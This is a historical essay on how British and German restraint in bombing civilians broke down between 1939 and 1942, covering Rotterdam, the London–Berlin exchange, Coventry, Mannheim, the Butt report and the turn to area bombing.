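Some in the RAF thought that German conduct in Poland had released Britain from its promise. On 7 September Air Commodore John Slessor, the Air Ministry's director of plans, suggested that it might be desirable to strike at Germany while its forces were busy in the east. He ruled out indiscriminate attacks on civilians but regarded oil and the power stations of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, as legitimate targets. According to Sallagar, the government preferred to wait until Germany bombed Britain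 or France, or invaded the Low Countries. The French army was equally cautious, making only a token advance towards the German frontier defences. When the Labour MP Hugh Dalton asked whether the War Cabinet was keeping in mind its treaty obligation to give Poland all the support in its power, Chamberlain replied that it certainly was but gave no details, according to Hansard.

### Why both sides held back

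The best-documented motive for Allied restraint is fear of retaliation. The French would not approve any British raid that might bring German bombers over French cities. They also wanted all available bombers, including the heavy ones, to attack German troop columns if Germany invaded. On 15 April 1940 General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, still opposed attacks on railway yards, oil plants and industry, arguing that Germany would retaliate far more destructively. The commander of the British air forces in France told him he was living in a "fools' paradise" if he thought the Germans would spare industry for longer than suited them. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), shows that senior British airmen shared some of Gamelin's fear. At a conference on 28 April the vice-chief of the Air Staff, Richard Peirse,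 estimated that Germany could mount a bombing effort four times as heavy as Britain's. He thought it foolish to provoke one unless Bomber Command could promise decisive results, which it could not.

This fear was closely connected with Bomber Command's weakness. At the end of September the command had 480 aircraft ready for operations, against about 1,500 German long-range bombers. Ten of its 33 front-line squadrons were in France with slow, single-engined Battles that could not have reached Germany from England. The command also needed its trained crews to build the much larger force it was planning. In January 1940 its commander, Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, questioned a plan to attack the Ruhr power stations, in which the command might have lost half the attacking force or more, according to Weapons and Warfare. But Slessor had seen that weakness could also be a reason to attack early, while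 most of the Luftwaffe was in Poland. The government rejected his suggestion partly because the raids would kill civilians in the Ruhr and it did not want to be blamed for starting that kind of war.

Germany had less reason to fear an exchange of raids, and its restraint owed more to the order in which Hitler planned to fight. In October he told his commanders that he would first destroy the Allied armies and occupy the Low Countries, which would shield the Ruhr and provide bases close to Britain. The "ruthless employment" of the Luftwaffe against the British will to resist would follow "at the given moment". He first set the western offensive for November, then postponed it twenty-nine times because of the weather, his generals' reluctance and, in January, the loss of secret plans in a plane that came down in Belgium. Much of the long quiet in the west therefore resulted from delays he had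 not planned.

Legro (1994) argues more generally, in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, that Luftwaffe officers shared the army's outlook, saw their main task as supporting the land battle, and had not prepared the equipment or plans for a large bombing campaign against civilians. This helps explain why they did not press Hitler to bomb London. Their focus on the land battle did not protect cities in the army's path, such as Warsaw.

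Hitler may also have hoped that Britain would make peace. He made public offers in speeches on 19 September and 6 October, and bombing London would have ruined any chance they had. Sallagar doubts that Hitler would have offered terms the Allies could accept, and says he had already decided, at least tentatively, to attack in the west before the first speech.

The evidence that American opinion affected the bombing orders is mostly indirect. Britain told Washington about its secret bombing instructions within days of going to war, which suggests that it wanted credit for them. On 2 December, after Soviet aircraft had bombed Helsinki, Roosevelt (1939) asked American manufacturers, in *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians*, to consider such conduct before selling aircraft to the nations responsible. The Allies were buying American aircraft and had much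 to lose, whereas Germany could not have got any through the British blockade. But Hitler wanted to keep the United States out of the war. According to Legro, he initially restricted submarine attacks to avoid conflict with Britain and America, and he may well have had the same reason for caution in the air.

The effect of moral scruples is harder to isolate, because restraint was usually also prudent. British crews took risks to spare civilians, most clearly on 18 December, and ministers were reluctant to kill women and children even in well-aimed raids. But the Cabinet had agreed on 1 September to accept civilian deaths if Germany began unrestricted bombing, so its scruples kept it only from starting such a war. Hitler's conduct in Poland makes it difficult to believe that scruples played any part in his restraint.

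### How much the pledges mattered

Britain, France and Germany had already decided to restrict bombing when they promised to do so. British planners had favoured restricted bombing since the Czech crisis of 1938, because they thought it might save Britain from attack while Germany fought in the east. In their joint declaration, which Hansard reproduces, Britain and France said that they had sent their commanders instructions "some time ago". Hitler signed his directive the day before Roosevelt's appeal, and told the president that the Luftwaffe already had orders to attack only military objectives.

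The Allies kept their promises even though Germany broke the conditions attached to them. On 3 September a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. By October, as Legro notes, German submarines were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. Under the joint declaration, these attacks released the Allies from their promises even without the raids on Poland.

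Legro treats the pledges as a genuine accord between Britain and Germany. They gave each side a rough standard for judging the other's raids, which may have helped in March 1940, when both governments could see that the attacks on Scapa Flow and Sylt had been aimed at bases. They also made it more politically damaging to bomb a city first, especially in the United States. These effects were probably modest, and they depended on each side having its own reasons to hold back. Germany had made Poland the same promise, but Poland could not threaten German cities and its allies would not do so on its behalf.

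Allied plans allowed for ending restraint even if Germany had not breached the pledges. In October 1939 the British Chiefs of Staff proposed a full-scale attack on the Ruhr if Germany took action in the west that "looked like being decisive", whether or not it had bombed civilians. A directive to Bomber Command on 13 April 1940 covered two cases. If unrestricted air warfare began without an invasion of the Low Countries, Bomber Command would attack oil plants, power stations, coking plants and gasworks by night, along with other targets that gave off enough light for crews to find. If Germany did invade, Bomber Command would attack troops, railway yards and oil plants in and around the Ruhr. Webster and Frankland remark that nobody knew which of these targets the crews could hit.

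The French government accepted the second plan at a meeting of the Supreme War Council on 23 April. The invasion would trigger the plan even if it involved no bombing of civilians. The plan's targets included oil plants that were not on the list British commanders had been following since September.

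## How restraint broke down, May to December 1940

When Germany attacked the Low Countries and France on 10 May 1940, British airmen still had orders not to bomb German industry. By December the War Cabinet had approved a raid on the centre of Mannheim. Accidents contributed to the escalation, but each government chose how to respond to them, and nearly always described its own bombing as a reply to the enemy's.

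| Date (1940) | Event | Accident or deliberate | What the attacking government said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | German aircraft bomb Freiburg | accident | blamed the Allies |
| 14 May | German aircraft bomb Rotterdam | planned attack; failure to cancel it disputed | support for troops in a defended city |
| 15 May | British bombers attack the Ruhr | deliberate | attack on military objectives |
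| 24 August | German bombs fall on central London | accident | – |
| 25 August | British bombers attack Berlin | deliberate | reply to the bombs on London, aimed at military targets |
| 7 September | Germany begins mass attacks on London | deliberate | reprisal for British night raids |
| 14 November | German bombers burn the centre of Coventry | deliberate; aim disputed | reprisal for a raid on Munich |
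| 16 December | British bombers attack the centre of Mannheim | deliberate | reply to German raids on British cities |

### Freiburg and the first days of the offensive

On the afternoon of 10 May, three Heinkel bombers left Bavaria to attack Dijon in eastern France, with an airfield at Dole as their alternative target. The crews got lost over Germany and, believing they had crossed the Rhine into France, bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people.

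The German news agency announced that three enemy aircraft had attacked an open town. It threatened that Germany would answer any further raid of this kind by sending five times as many aircraft against a British or French town. Local officials soon found German markings on the bomb fragments, but the government kept to its story. In December Hitler was still telling armaments workers in Berlin that Churchill had begun the bombing of civilians at Freiburg. After the war some people suspected that Hitler had ordered the raid as a pretext, but there is no good evidence for this, and the crews' navigation errors explain the raid well enough.

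The British government also announced that day that it reserved the right to take "appropriate" action if Germany bombed civilians in Britain, in France or in any country that Britain was helping. Butler's *Grand Strategy* (1957), an official history of the higher direction of the war, quotes the announcement. Britain could therefore use its bombers in response to a German raid on a Dutch or Belgian town, even if no bomb had fallen on Britain.

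The British soon had an incident of this kind. On 11 May a German bomber dropped four bombs on the centre of Amsterdam, killing 44 people. The aircraft may have been damaged and shedding weight after a raid on Schiphol airport, or it may have been aiming at an army communications centre about 350 metres away, and nobody on the ground could have told which.

That night British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, a German town west of the Rhine. Legro calls this the first strategic raid of the war, possibly an accidental one, and notes that another historian suggested Bomber Command acted without permission. A simpler explanation is that the raid was aimed at German communications. According to Butler, the command had already detached two squadrons to attack these west of the Rhine, and railways and roads towards the front ran through Mönchengladbach. The War Cabinet had not yet allowed attacks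 east of the river, where most of the Ruhr's industry lay.

### Rotterdam

By 13 May German troops had reached Rotterdam but could not cross the river into the main part of the city. That evening the German Eighteenth Army ordered the local commander, General Rudolf Schmidt, to break resistance by every means and, if necessary, to threaten and carry out the destruction of the town. Schmidt planned an assault for the next afternoon. About 100 dive-bombers were to attack first, between 1.30 and 2 p.m.

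An appendix by the Air Ministry's historians in Butler reconstructs what happened on 14 May:

- At 10.30 a.m. the Dutch received an ultimatum threatening the complete destruction of the city unless they surrendered within two hours.
- At 12.10 p.m. Schmidt learned that they were likely to surrender, and sent the air force a message postponing the attack.
- At about 12.30 the Dutch commander replied by asking for the name and rank of the officer who had sent the ultimatum, which the Germans had left out. They took this as an attempt to gain time, probably correctly.
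- At 1.20 Schmidt's officers handed over new terms, with a deadline of 4.30 and no threat.
- At 1.30 the bombers arrived. Schmidt ordered his men to fire red flares to turn them back. About half the crews saw the flares and held their bombs. The others dropped 94 tons on the city.

The fires destroyed the old centre. Rotterdam surrendered two hours later, and the rest of the Dutch army capitulated the next day. Reports at the time put the dead at about 30,000. Butler puts civilian deaths at about 980, and a more recent count is 1,150 dead, including 210 soldiers.

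The Germans undoubtedly planned to bomb Rotterdam. The dispute is whether anyone in the air force knew the attack had been postponed and let it go ahead. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, and Albert Kesselring, who commanded the air fleet, both said after the war that the raid was purely tactical. Kesselring also said he had not known that the two sides were negotiating. The Air Ministry's historians found this hard to believe, because Göring admitted at his trial that Rotterdam was in radio contact with the air fleet through his headquarters. They thought Göring had probably overruled Schmidt to frighten the Dutch into surrendering. They also noticed that the air force had sent Heinkels, which carried a much bigger load, instead of the dive-bombers in the army's plan.

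This is suggestive, but no record survives of what Göring and Kesselring told each other that morning. Half the crews obeyed the flares signalling them to stop, which also counts against a simple terror raid. The ultimatum is better evidence of German intentions than the muddle over the flares because, whoever failed to recall the aircraft, the German army had threatened to destroy a city to make it surrender.

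As at Warsaw, the Germans were attacking a defended city with their troops at its edge, which gave them some legal ground for bombing it. But by 1.30 p.m. a surrender was under discussion, so they had much less military need to do so.

### The decision of 15 May

On 15 May the War Cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine, and that night 99 British bombers set out for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr. They did little damage. According to Webster and Frankland, the raid began a British bombing offensive that lasted almost exactly five years.

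Ministers decided to bomb the Ruhr the day after Rotterdam, and the false death toll made the decision easier to defend. But they also had other reasons to act. German tanks had broken through the French line at Sedan, the Dutch had stopped fighting, and Britain and France had agreed in April that an invasion of the Low Countries would be reason enough to attack the Ruhr. The Air Staff had abandoned the idea of a binding promise long before. In October 1939, as Butler records, its chief wrote to the head of the British air mission in France that German conduct in Poland had released Britain from its pledge to Roosevelt, and that British action was now "governed entirely by expediency". Rotterdam therefore probably affected the timing and public justification of the Ruhr raids more than the decision to make them.

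Germany did not retaliate or carry out its threat to reply fivefold, even though British aircraft were now bombing German towns almost every week. General Walter Warlimont of the German high command later recalled that Hitler thought someone had panicked during the battle in France and ordered the first raids, or that the RAF had acted on its own. Legro finds that until the fall of France, German bombers attacked targets unconnected with the ground fighting during only four days in June, when they raided aircraft factories in Paris and fuel depots at Marseilles.

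### British raids on Germany that summer

The new campaign conflicted with the orders of 1939, which had protected factories and most fuel stores. On 31 May the Chiefs of Staff obtained new instructions that defined "military objective" much more broadly. Crews still had to be able to identify the target, and deliberate attacks on civilians remained illegal. But the duty of care was now to avoid "undue loss of civil life", which implied that some civilian deaths were acceptable.

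A directive of 4 June shows how hard the Air Staff found it to keep night bombing within these limits. Crews were to look first for oil plants and then for aircraft factories. If they could see neither, they could attack "any self-illuminating target", such as a blast furnace, or any other target they could identify. The Air Staff added that bombing must in no circumstances "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action", but a crew over a blacked-out country could comply by bombing a light they judged to come from a factory.

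In July the Air Staff tried to concentrate bombing on five aircraft factories, five aircraft depots and five oil plants. Sir Charles Portal, who had commanded Bomber Command since April, replied that average crews could be certain of finding only three of the ten aircraft targets, even by moonlight. He also disliked the choice of isolated sites, because the many bombs that missed would "hit nothing else of importance and do no damage". On this reasoning, a factory in a city was a better target than an isolated one, because bombs that missed the factory would still hit the city. The rules of 1923 were based on the opposite preference, for isolated targets. The Air Staff rejected Portal's argument for the time being, and told him that the effect on morale should be a by-product of material destruction, not its purpose.

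Each side knew its own crews' orders but judged the enemy's bombing by where the bombs fell. The Germans, who could not read the British directives, saw small numbers of aircraft arrive at night and drop bombs across the countryside and in towns, often far from anything of military value. British officers had an equally low opinion of German bombing. On 5 September Sir Richard Peirse, the vice-chief of the Air Staff, assured Churchill that British night bombing was effective because it was "planned", whereas the Germans' was "sporadic and mainly harassing".

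### London and Berlin

Hitler kept London off the list of targets while he waited to see whether Britain would make peace, and then while the Luftwaffe tried to defeat the British fighter force. In a directive of 1 August he reserved for himself any decision on "retaliatory terror attacks". Even so, on 15 August German aircraft attacking the aerodrome at Croydon, on London's southern edge, killed about sixty people.

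On the night of 24 August, twelve bombers set out for aircraft factories at Rochester and oil tanks at Thameshaven, both some twenty miles east of London. They flew too far and bombed the city instead. The damage was light, and Legro counts four dead. He and Butler both treat the bombing as unintentional. Hitler was reportedly so angry that he transferred the crews to the infantry.

The next night British bombers bombed Berlin. Legro writes that about a hundred set out, while Butler writes that there were only a few. The accounts probably differ because about a hundred aircraft flew against targets across Germany that night, but only roughly half were sent to Berlin and fewer found it through thick cloud. The raid on Berlin destroyed a wooden summer-house and injured two people. The bombers returned several times in the following days, and on the night of 28 August they killed about ten Berliners.

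The War Cabinet maintained that these raids were aimed only at military targets. Butler comments that crews could not possibly have observed the distinction. Ministers also noted that the way Germany was bombing might soon force them to consider a "temporary but marked departure" from the policy. Churchill had already suggested to Portal that British bombers should scatter their bombs as widely as possible over German cities.

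It is uncertain whether Churchill thought Germany had bombed London on purpose. The raid involved twelve aircraft and did slight damage, so it did not look like the start of a major offensive. Legro repeats a claim that Britain knew from intercepted signals that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, but this claim should carry little weight because it depends on a single interview by David Irving, whom an English court later found to have distorted historical evidence. Churchill would hardly have needed such knowledge anyway, since in July he had asked the Air Ministry to be ready to bomb Berlin from 1 September if Germany attacked London.

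Another theory is that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London and so relieve the RAF's fighter airfields. This did happen, but Legro notes that there is little direct evidence Churchill planned it. The fighter force was also in less danger on 25 August than two weeks later, so he had less reason to try anything so desperate.

Hitler answered in a speech in Berlin on 4 September. He said that the British came at night because they could not fly over Germany by day, and that they dropped a bomb wherever they saw a light. He claimed that he had not responded for three months because he had expected them to stop. He said Germany would now drop a hundred times as much, and would erase British cities if the British attacked German cities on a large scale. His description of British tactics was propaganda, but it closely resembled the instruction about self-illuminating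 targets.

The following day Hitler ordered attacks on large cities by day and night, above all on London. On the afternoon of 7 September some 350 bombers attacked the docks and industrial districts of the East End, and more came after dark to bomb by the light of the fires. About 430 people died. Göring told the German public in a broadcast that Hitler had ordered the attacks as reprisals.

The target list was less extreme than the speech. It included docks, power stations, gasworks and arms factories, and on 14 September Hitler refused a request from the Luftwaffe's chief of staff to bomb residential districts simply to cause panic, which he wanted to keep as a last resort. This made little difference to people living beside the docks. The attacks continued for 57 nights almost without a break.

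### Whether a stray raid caused the Blitz

In the popular account, a lost German crew bombed London, Churchill ordered the bombing of Berlin in revenge, and an enraged Hitler began the Blitz (the German night bombing of British cities in 1940–41). The dates fit this account, since Hitler lifted his ban on attacking London soon after British bombs fell on Berlin. Until then he had kept control over attacks on the city and punished men who broke the ban. Anger and concern for prestige may well have influenced him, since Göring had boasted that no enemy aircraft would reach Berlin.

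But the account leaves out most of the summer. When Hitler complained about night raids on 4 September, he referred to the previous three months, not just the previous ten days. The Luftwaffe was already bombing other British cities. According to Webster and Frankland, it attacked Birmingham, Bristol, Liverpool and the South Wales area the night the stray bombs fell on London, and returned to Liverpool in force on four successive nights at the end of August. The British had also been preparing to bomb Berlin since July, although Churchill had linked the plan to an attack on London.

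Germany also had a military reason for the change. It needed control of the air before autumn weather made an invasion of England impossible, and attacks on airfields had not achieved this. Kesselring and others believed the RAF had very few fighters left and would have to send them up to defend London. They were wrong about the numbers, but their argument did not depend on the British raids on Berlin.

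The stray raid is therefore best seen as a trigger. Without it, Churchill might have waited longer to bomb Berlin, and Hitler might have kept his ban on bombing London until the invasion or lifted it a few weeks later for purely military reasons. London would very likely have been bombed eventually, because each air force was already bombing the other country's industrial towns at night and hitting whatever lay around the targets.

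The same evidence helps clarify the older dispute over who began city bombing. Germans blamed Britain and cited J. M. Spaight, a former Air Ministry official who boasted in 1944 that Britain had bombed targets on the German mainland first. He was broadly right about the exchange between the two countries, since Britain began regular raids on German industry far behind the front in May and Germany did not reply in kind for weeks. But German aircraft had already wrecked whole districts of Warsaw and Rotterdam, and Germany was the first of the two to mount a mass attack on the other's capital.

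### Reprisals in the autumn

Both governments called their raids reprisals and insisted that they were aiming at military objectives. These claims were hard to reconcile, since a lawful attack on a military target does not need to be justified as a reprisal. By making both claims, a government could tell neutrals that it was obeying the law and tell its own people that it was hitting back.

The idea of reprisal also influenced the orders to crews. On 9 September Bomber Command reminded its captains that industrial areas always contained a very large number of targets. Citing the "indiscriminate nature" of German attacks, it told them to make every effort to find and bomb these targets instead of bringing their bombs home. No minister had announced a change of policy, but a crew that could not find its assigned factory now had more encouragement to bomb something else nearby.

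Two days later Portal proposed open reprisals. He listed twenty German towns, including Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Mannheim. He wanted to warn them by radio that each indiscriminate German raid on a British town would bring an indiscriminate raid on one of them. In each reprisal, about 150 aircraft would drop a total of 130 tons of bombs. If the government did not want to announce such a policy, he suggested attacking a town such as Essen, the whole of which could "for practical purposes be regarded as a military objective". Or crews could aim at military targets in the other towns, "with the knowledge" that the normal spread of bombs would devastate the surroundings.

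His first version came closest to a reprisal in the legal sense, because the Germans would have known what they had to stop doing. The other two would have caused much the same destruction without making that clear. The Air Staff did not immediately accept any of them. Its planners still maintained, as Webster and Frankland drily put it, that British crews had enough training to find important precise targets.

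Events in London soon weakened this position. In mid-September the Luftwaffe began dropping naval mines by parachute. These were powerful weapons, but they drifted on the wind and nobody could aim them. On 19 September the War Cabinet took them as proof that Germany no longer even pretended to attack military objectives, and agreed to bomb Berlin in reply. On the night of the 23rd, 119 aircraft set out for the city. The Air Staff told Portal that Berlin had no targets important to its main plans, but that he should attack it to cause the greatest possible disturbance to industry and to "the civil population generally".

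In October Portal became head of the RAF, and Peirse took over Bomber Command. A draft directive that month proposed regular attacks on twenty or thirty German towns, chosen for their size and for the importance of the "military objectives" in them. Somebody then crossed out the word "military". Peirse asked for a shorter list because he had too few aircraft. He estimated that only one in five aircraft found the target on long flights, and one in three on short ones.

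The War Cabinet approved the policy on 30 October. It agreed that the objectives would still be military, but that the people living around them "must be made to feel the weight of the war". The paper put to ministers presented this as a somewhat broader interpretation of existing policy. The directive to Peirse kept oil plants as the first choice in good weather. On other nights he was to attack towns, starting fires with incendiary bombs and then aiming at them to stop the fire services putting them out. Webster and Frankland regard this as the official end of the fiction that bombers were attacking military objectives in the towns. Butler is more cautious. He calls the decision an important step but doubts that area bombing had a definite starting date. The wording of the orders makes a strong case for 30 October, because crews told to aim at fires in a town were not aiming at a military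 objective.

### Coventry and Mannheim

On 8 November British bombers attacked Munich, where Hitler was marking the anniversary of his failed 1923 coup. Six nights later about 450 German bombers attacked Coventry, a city in the English Midlands with many aircraft and engine works. They killed 568 people and burned out most of the medieval centre, including the cathedral. German spokesmen called the raid a reprisal for Munich, and German propagandists coined the verb "to coventrate" for destroying a city in this way.

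Coventry was a real example of the problem posed by an engine works among houses. German planners had assigned individual factories to their bomber units, including the Alvis aero-engine works and a maker of piston rings, which suggests an attempt to hit military objectives. But many of the workshops stood in or near the centre, and a specialist unit guided by radio beams opened the raid by starting fires for the other bombers to follow. Whether the Germans meant to destroy the factories or the city is still disputed. They probably saw no need to choose, since burning the city would also stop the factories, at least for a time. Coventry would have been an obvious target even if no one had bombed Munich.

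Heavy raids on Birmingham and Bristol followed. In December the War Cabinet considered a "crash concentration" against a single German city, to cause the greatest possible havoc in a built-up area. According to Butler, ministers heard that Britain had never sent more than eighty bombers against one town, although he gives a figure of 119 for the September raid on Berlin. They approved one such attack "by way of experiment" and confirmed that the existing policy still stood. The target chosen was Mannheim, an industrial city on the Rhine.

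The plan resembled the German method at Coventry. Wellingtons with the most experienced crews would drop incendiaries, and the aircraft behind them would aim at the fires. Peirse later said that the object was to concentrate as much damage as possible "in the centre of the town". No earlier British raid had targeted a city centre. In this respect Mannheim went beyond Coventry, where the Germans could at least cite their list of factories.

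On the night of 16 December, 134 bombers took off in bright moonlight, and 102 crews reported attacking Mannheim. They said the centre was in flames, and Peirse sent his congratulations. Five days later a Spitfire photographed the city in daylight. The pictures showed considerable damage, but the bombs had fallen over a wide area. Some of the first fires had started in the wrong place, and later crews had bombed those. The raid killed 34 people, far fewer than died at Coventry.

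Peirse told his commanders that the operation had failed in its main purpose. He wrote that in future attacks of this kind he counted on the great majority of the bombs falling within half a mile of the aiming point. A circle with that radius covers about two square kilometres, roughly fifty times the area of a factory 200 metres square.

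## From military targets to whole cities, 1941–45

Peirse had little reason to think his crews could put most of their bombs within half a mile of an aiming point. On 24 December 1940, a few days after the flight over Mannheim, a British aircraft photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen in the Ruhr. Bomber Command believed 296 aircraft had attacked the plants with 262 tons of high explosive, but the photographs showed no major damage to either.

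The Air Staff had planned to destroy Germany's oil plants one by one, assuming that crews would miss by no more than 300 yards on average. In April 1941 it raised this estimate to about 1,000 yards, or 600 in the best moonlight. Portal concluded that night bombers could not hit oil plants, despite their importance to Germany, and the Air Staff looked for larger targets.

On 9 July 1941 the Air Staff ordered crews to attack nine railway targets in the Ruhr area on moonlit nights, and whole towns such as Hamburg and Bremen on darker ones. It had chosen the railway targets partly because they were close to industrial districts, so bombs that missed could still damage the morale of the people living there. Portal had made the same argument a year earlier, and the Air Staff had rejected it.

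### The Butt report

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that crews were finding even these targets. At his request D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared crews' reports with the photographs their aircraft had taken. In the first half of August 1941 Butt examined 633 photographs from night raids in June and July. If he could identify the ground in a photograph, he could tell how far the aircraft had been from the target its crew claimed to have attacked. He counted the attack as a success if the aircraft had been within five miles of the target. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a crew counted as successful might still have bombed open fields.

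| Raids | Share of reported attacks within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All | one in three |
| On French ports | two in three |
| On Germany | one in four |
| On the Ruhr | one in ten |
| Under a full moon | two in five |
| With no moon | one in fifteen |

These proportions left out the third or so of crews who admitted that they had not attacked their target. Of all the aircraft sent, only about 22 per cent came within five miles of the target, which is why the historian Tami Davis Biddle, in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002), gives Butt's result as about one crew in five.

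Peirse did not believe Butt's findings. He wrote that crews this inaccurate could not have caused the damage that Bomber Command knew it had caused. As Biddle points out, most of his information about the damage came from the crews' own accounts. The newspapers drew on similar information. On 9 August, while Butt was at work, a New Zealand paper ran a report from London headlined *BLAZING INFERNO IN RUHR ARMS WORKS*, which described great damage from bombing in good visibility at Essen and other towns.

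Other officers objected that the weather in June and July had been poor, that the photographs covered only about a tenth of the sorties, and that crews had taken nearly half the photographs before or after releasing their bombs. Bomber Command's senior staff officer also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, although Arthur Harris later said that they gave them to their best crews. These were fair criticisms of Butt's exact figures, but his proportions would have ruled out attacks on single factories even if they were wrong by half. Portal also doubted the figures, but he accepted that navigation was perhaps his greatest operational problem. Post-war studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

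### The chance of hitting a factory

Butt's main result gives a rough idea of how often a bomb would hit a factory. A standard measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. If bombs scatter equally in every direction and thin out with distance along a bell curve, the chance P that a bomb lands within a distance r of the aiming point is

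P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

When r equals the CEP, the exponent is −1 and P is one half, as the definition requires.

If a third of the bombs fell within five miles of the target, then 2^(−(5/CEP)²) is two thirds, so (5/CEP)² is about 0.585 and the CEP is about 6.5 miles. For a large factory with a radius of a quarter of a mile, (0.25/6.5)² is about 0.0015 and P is about 0.001, so about one bomb in a thousand would hit it.

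| Radius of target | Example | Chance that a bomb lands inside |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ mile | large factory | 0.1% |
| 1 mile | town centre | 1.6% |
| 3 miles | large city | 14% |
| 5 miles | Butt's circle | 33% |

The estimate of one hit in a thousand assumes a circular spread, and Butt counted aircraft rather than bombs. Some crews recognised their target and aimed reasonably well, while others were lost. On the night of 1 October 1941, observers reported aircraft bound for Karlsruhe and Stuttgart over 27 other places, from Aachen on the Belgian border to Chemnitz in Saxony. This mix of accurate and lost crews would put more bombs close to the target than the formula predicts, so the estimate is probably too low. Even at five times that rate, only one bomb in 200 would have hit the factory.

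### Stop, waste bombs or enlarge the target

Britain could stop bombing Germany, keep aiming at factories even though nearly all the bombs would miss, or choose targets large enough to hit.

The government considered cutting back the bombing. In late September 1941 Churchill told Portal that the offensive would be, at most, a "heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance" to Germany. After Bomber Command lost 37 of the 400 aircraft it sent out on 7 November, the Cabinet ordered it to save its strength for the spring. But ministers did not want to stop bombing altogether. Britain had no army on the continent and no other means of striking Germany directly, and the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June, was doing most of the fighting. Daylight bombing was not a practical alternative, because British fighters could not escort the bombers as far as Germany. Portal was convinced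 that a long-range fighter would always lose to a short-range one, but the American Mustang disproved this two years later.

Continuing to aim at factories would have achieved very little. The Air Ministry estimated that a typical raid might bring about 600 high-explosive bombs to the target area. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of each bomb hitting a large factory, a raid would average less than one hit. Many of the other bombs would fall in fields, where they would be wasted but would kill fewer people than if they were dropped on a town.

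The Air Staff therefore proposed to attack whole towns, and used the German raid on Coventry to work out how many bombers it would need. It estimated that the Germans had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants, that activity in the city had fallen by 63 per cent the next morning, and that recovery had taken 35 days. After six such raids, it supposed, a town would be beyond recovery. It then picked 43 German towns with some 15 million inhabitants:

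- One ton for every 800 people came to 18,750 tons a month.
- If only a quarter of the bombers found their target, they would have to set out with 75,000 tons.
- At three tons an aircraft, this meant 25,000 sorties a month.
- A squadron of 16 aircraft could fly about 100 sorties a month, so the plan needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 heavy bombers.

Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months. Churchill had asked for a bomber force on the largest possible scale, but he distrusted the arithmetic. He replied that even if bombing made all of Germany's towns largely uninhabitable, its war industry might carry on. Churchill also reminded Portal, as Biddle recounts, that the pre-war forecasts had led the government to provide 750,000 hospital beds for air raid casualties, of which it had never needed more than 6,000. Portal answered that if Churchill no longer believed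 in the bomber, Britain would have to plan on defeating Germany with its army and build a quite different air force. Churchill did not want that, and the programme went ahead, although Bomber Command never came near 4,000 aircraft.

### The directive of 14 February 1942

By early 1942 the Air Staff had a new navigational aid, Gee, which let a navigator work out his position by comparing the arrival times of radio pulses from stations in England. The Air Staff expected the Germans to learn to jam Gee within six months, so it wanted to use the system at once. On 14 February it sent Bomber Command a directive that made "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers, the primary object of the command's operations. The main targets were Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne.

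An appendix to the directive mentioned the industries in each town, and Portal worried that someone might take them for the targets. The next day he wrote a note in pencil to his deputy, Norman Bottomley, saying that "the aiming points are to be the built-up areas" and not the dockyards or aircraft factories. Under the orders of 1939, it would have been illegal for an officer to aim at houses because he could not locate a factory, but Portal's note required aiming at houses even when the factory was visible.

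Gee suited this policy because it was precise enough to find a city but not a factory. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the Canadian air force's official history, a crew with an accurate Gee reading knew only that it was somewhere inside a diamond three to four miles long and half a mile wide.

Portal and the Air Staff had settled on area bombing before Harris took over Bomber Command on 22 February, though it is often described as his policy and he pursued it with more conviction than anyone. Few others had a say in the decision. Churchill had approved a return to the full bombing of Germany, and the Defence Committee, a group of ministers and service chiefs, had accepted area bombing in principle the year before. The committee never ruled on the paper behind the new directive, and in mid-March the deputy heads of the three services still had not officially seen the text.

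### The argument for destroying houses

Cherwell sent Churchill a short calculation on 30 March, while the government was still arguing about whether the bombers would do more good hunting submarines. Studies of German raids on Hull and Birmingham suggested that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would survive about 14 sorties and drop some 40 tons, which would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If they dropped half their load, 200,000 tons, on the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, that would be enough on these figures to make 20 to 40 million people homeless, in towns with a total population of 22 million. Cherwell thought that losing a home damaged morale more than losing friends or even relatives, and that destruction on this scale would break the spirit of the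 German people.

Sir Henry Tizard, scientific adviser to the Air Staff, checked Cherwell's sums. He expected 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and thought it unsafe to assume that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on the towns. If every bomber lasted only 14 sorties, Britain would also use up all its new aircraft and end with a front line no stronger than before. He estimated that at most 50,000 tons of bombs would land on the towns, a quarter of Cherwell's figure. At Cherwell's rate per ton, this would make 5 to 10 million people homeless. Tizard thought the bombing would be very damaging but not decisive, and that Britain might lose the war at sea in the meantime. Cherwell answered that he had used round numbers to save the prime minister trouble, and that even Tizard's figures implied a catastrophe for Germany.

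Both men treated damage as proportional to the number of bombs, although a town already in ruins has few houses left to destroy. The weakest part of the case was the claim that destroying homes would break morale. The Government of Canada notes that closer study found no panic in the British cities Cherwell had used as evidence, and that air raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 per cent. One officer had concluded from the raids on Bristol that morale was more vulnerable than factories, but he changed his mind because morale had recovered so quickly. Portal and Harris preferred reports from prisoners, agents and neutral newspapers that German morale was more fragile than British morale.

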